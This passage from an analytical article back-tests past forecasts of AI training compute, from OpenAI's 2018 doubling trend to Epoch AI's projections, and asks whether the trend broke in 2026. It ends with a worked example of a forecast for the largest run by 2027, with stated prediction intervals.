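| Forecast | Error at GPT-3 (31 months) | Error at GPT-4 (65 months) | Error at Grok 4 (93 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 370x too high | 5,600x too high | 71,000x too high |
| Doubling every two years | 1.6x too high | 16x too low | 160x too low |
| No change | 1.5x too low | 100x too low | 2,400x too low |

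The extrapolation did worse than assuming no growth at every date. That comparison favors the no-growth assumption, because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend and the rest of the field needed years to catch up with it. The extrapolation starts too high, and its error then grows by a bit more than 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is about the difference between a 3.4-month doubling and growth of 4.2x per year. At GPT-4, the wrong slope accounts for a factor of about 240 in the error, and the high starting point accounts for a further factor of 24.

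OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three, so measurement error can't explain a miss of this size. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, but wrote that past trends are "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue".

A cost check in 2018 would have shown the problem. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. Starting from $5 million, a 570,000-fold increase in compute per run would require $2.8 trillion of hardware if runs stayed the same length. Even if performance per dollar doubled every two years, one training run would require over $400 billion of hardware. Within weeks, Carey (2018) questioned how long the growth could last in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Epoch AI later cited his analysis in support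 of the point that spending can't outgrow the economy by a wide margin for many years.

### Epoch AI's 2022 projections and 2024 retrodiction

In 2022, Epoch AI built that limit into its own projections, which it said were not predictions. It simulated 10,000 paths in which the doubling time for compute started at about six months and gradually lengthened to about 20 months, the pace of Moore's law. It gave a 75% weight to the fast trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to about twelve, and 5% to about eighteen.

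| Year | Median for the largest run | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^26 to 3.0 × 10^29 |

The 2025 projection didn't specify a month, so it could count as right or wrong depending on when in the year it is checked. At the start of 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well inside the projected range. In February, xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the top of the range. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly the bottom of the range projected for 2030.

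The range was too narrow because the simulations varied the growth rates and the date of the slowdown but left out the scatter of individual models around the trend. As a result, the top of the 2025 range was only 1.7 times the median. Adding scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude, as in the ten-point example, would have raised the top to about 3.4 × 10^26, still a little below Grok-3's compute. The assumed slowdown explains little of the miss, since with a fast trend lasting eight years, Epoch AI's formula lowers the 2025 figure by a factor of only about 1.4.

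Epoch AI's 2024 study used a simpler method, starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and applying growth of 4x to 5x per year. This gives 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, compared with an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. By December 2023 it gives 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra.

This is a retrodiction, not a forecast, because the data behind the 4x to 5x range included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI also reported that data up to June 2020 would have given slopes of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x per year for frontier models. The table extrapolates from GPT-3 at 3.2x, 4x, 5x and 6.9x per year.

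| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models, data to June 2020) | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| 4x (2024 study) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 5x (2024 study) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| 6.9x (frontier models, data to June 2020) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^27 | 8.9 × 10^28 |
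| Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | none |

Epoch AI correctly judged the range from the earlier data reasonably consistent with what happened, but the range was wide. Its ends differ by a factor of 9 for GPT-4 and 51 for Grok 4. The steeper slope, which came from the frontier models, overshot Grok 4 by a factor of 12, even though frontier models look like the natural choice for forecasting the largest run. Averaging the logarithms of the two rates gives 4.7x per year, which would have predicted all three models within a factor of two. Nobody seems to have published that forecast in 2020, so part of its success is hindsight.

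Grok 4 is the only real test of the range of 4x to 5x a year, because it came out 14 months after the study. Starting from Gemini Ultra, the record-holder when Epoch AI published, growth at that rate would give 4.5 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a good result for a simple line, but it is only one outcome at a short horizon.

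### Whether the trend broke in 2026

The same lines reach 2.5 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in December 2026. On December 4, Anthropic's Kaplan published the company's loss curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the accompanying compute disclosure: most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. The forecasts are 25 to 110 times that 10^26 figure.

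However, the line is for the largest run by any developer, while the disclosure is about most of one company's models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, guessed that Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that its next big model would use about 1.5 × 10^27. Both would be below the line. Anthropic has also postponed that next model's pretraining by at least six weeks for safety work, so its date is weak evidence of what the company could afford.

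Estimates for other developers would settle the matter, but none seem to be public for OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 or xAI's Grok 5. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), xAI is training seven models at its Colossus II data centre, two of them with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, and had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. Training compute can't be calculated from these parameter counts without the number of training tokens.

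The hardware for a run on the trend line exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus II has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At roughly 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation, the whole site could perform 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A seventh of the site could perform only about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, barely more than Grok 4's training compute. The site also supplies Anthropic with computing power under agreements covering about 325,000 chips.

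The lack of a new record is mild evidence of a slowdown. The ten record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 arrived about seven months apart on average, and 17 months have passed since the last one. If records came at random at that rate, there would be about a 9% chance of a gap this long. But the gap could also appear without a slowdown if developers haven't disclosed newer records.

The public data show that the compute trend no longer describes the typical model of a leading company, but not whether the trend itself broke. Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing about 4x per year, as You found, so the company wasn't short of chips. It evidently used much of the extra compute for something other than larger single training runs.

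The disclosure also affects forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its mid-2025 list had two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 was a speculative estimate. California's and New York's AI laws use the same threshold to define frontier models, so overestimating the number of models above it would also overstate how many those laws cover. The projection's target date is less than a month away, and it may be impossible to check the projection because so few figures are published.

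### Capability forecasts that start from compute

Capability forecasts depend less on whether the largest run is on trend than on whether compute still predicts what a model can do. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and METR gave it a time horizon of 59 minutes. A year later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Nesov thinks probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, compute grew at most threefold. The forum fit described earlier, in which ten times the compute goes with five times the task length, then predicts a horizon of about two hours, a sixth of METR's estimate.

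Uncertainty in the older model's compute is too small to explain the whole gap. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the prediction rises to 4.6 hours, still below the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, which could plausibly explain a factor of two. Most of the rest presumably came from better training methods, which Kaplan says drove most of the recent growth in capability.

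Using loss instead of compute doesn't fix the forecast. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, which improves the model further.

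Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a mismatch in the other direction. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but capability has not accelerated equivalently. Companies measure loss on different text, so these figures are comparable only within a company, but the relation between loss and capability changed in both.

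Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. In that case, a fit of capability against compute would predict no progress for that developer. A fit against time would include the effect of better methods, but it would assume that they keep improving at the same pace. Forecasters who still want to forecast from compute need a separate estimate of how fast methods improve.

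### Writing the forecast down

The back-tests above were hard to score because OpenAI's trend had no interval, Epoch AI's 2022 projection had no month, and Epoch AI didn't state what would make it abandon the 2024 range. Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 is a better example of how to test a trend on past data. It lists its filters in order, explains how it fills in missing number formats, includes its code, and repeats the fit for the top 5, 10 and 15 models and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. A forecast also needs a prediction interval, a scenario in which growth changes, and a date on which someone can judge whether it was wrong.

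The table gives an example of such a report for the largest training run of any model released by the end of 2027, assuming that shocks are persistent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data rule | GPT-3, the record at the start of the decade, and every later record above 10^25 FLOP, the range Epoch AI searched most thoroughly: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok-3 and Grok 4 |
| Window | May 2020 to July 2025 |
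| Exclusions | Records between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are below 10^25 FLOP |
| Error model | Random walk with drift: growth of 4.2x per year, with yearly shocks of 0.23 orders of magnitude |
| Central forecast | 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 80% prediction interval | 3.4 × 10^27 to 9.5 × 10^28 |
| 95% prediction interval | 7 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^29 |
| Without Grok-3 and Grok 4 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| If Grok 4 is still the true record in December 2026 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
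| Growth of 3.3x per year from July 2025 | 9.5 × 10^27 |
| Growth of 2.5x per year from July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| Observation that retires the fit | No model released by June 30, 2027 has an Epoch AI estimate of at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP |

The growth rate depends only on the first and last records, as in any random walk with drift. The 95% interval is wide, a factor of 25 either way, mostly because four changes between records are too few to estimate the size of the shocks precisely. A forecaster could narrow it by adding the smaller records. Assuming independent errors would also narrow it, but that assumption needs evidence.

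Deleting both Grok models leaves the central forecast unchanged, since growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra was also 4.2x per year. The forecast is more sensitive to the fact that no larger training run has been reported since July 2025. If no developer has used more compute than Grok 4, growth since GPT-3 has averaged only 3.1x per year, and the forecast falls by a factor of 11, a bigger change than either slowdown scenario produces. A published forecast should therefore include a probability that a larger run already exists, which can't be estimated from the regression.

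The two slower rates come from hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3x per year. The largest run would grow at that rate if it always used the same share of the largest site for the same length of time. The other rate, 2.5x per year, is the growth in chip sales, the limit described in the section on changes in growth.

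The threshold for retiring the fit is the bottom of its 80% interval for mid-2027, so a correct fit would fail the test about one time in ten. The rule deliberately counts a missing estimate as a failure, because once developers stop releasing enough information to estimate their largest runs, nobody can tell whether the line still holds. Grok 5 may provide the first test. In November 2026, Elon Musk suggested that it might need only another two or three months. An estimate well above 2 × 10^27 FLOP would show that the gap in the record was due to missing data.
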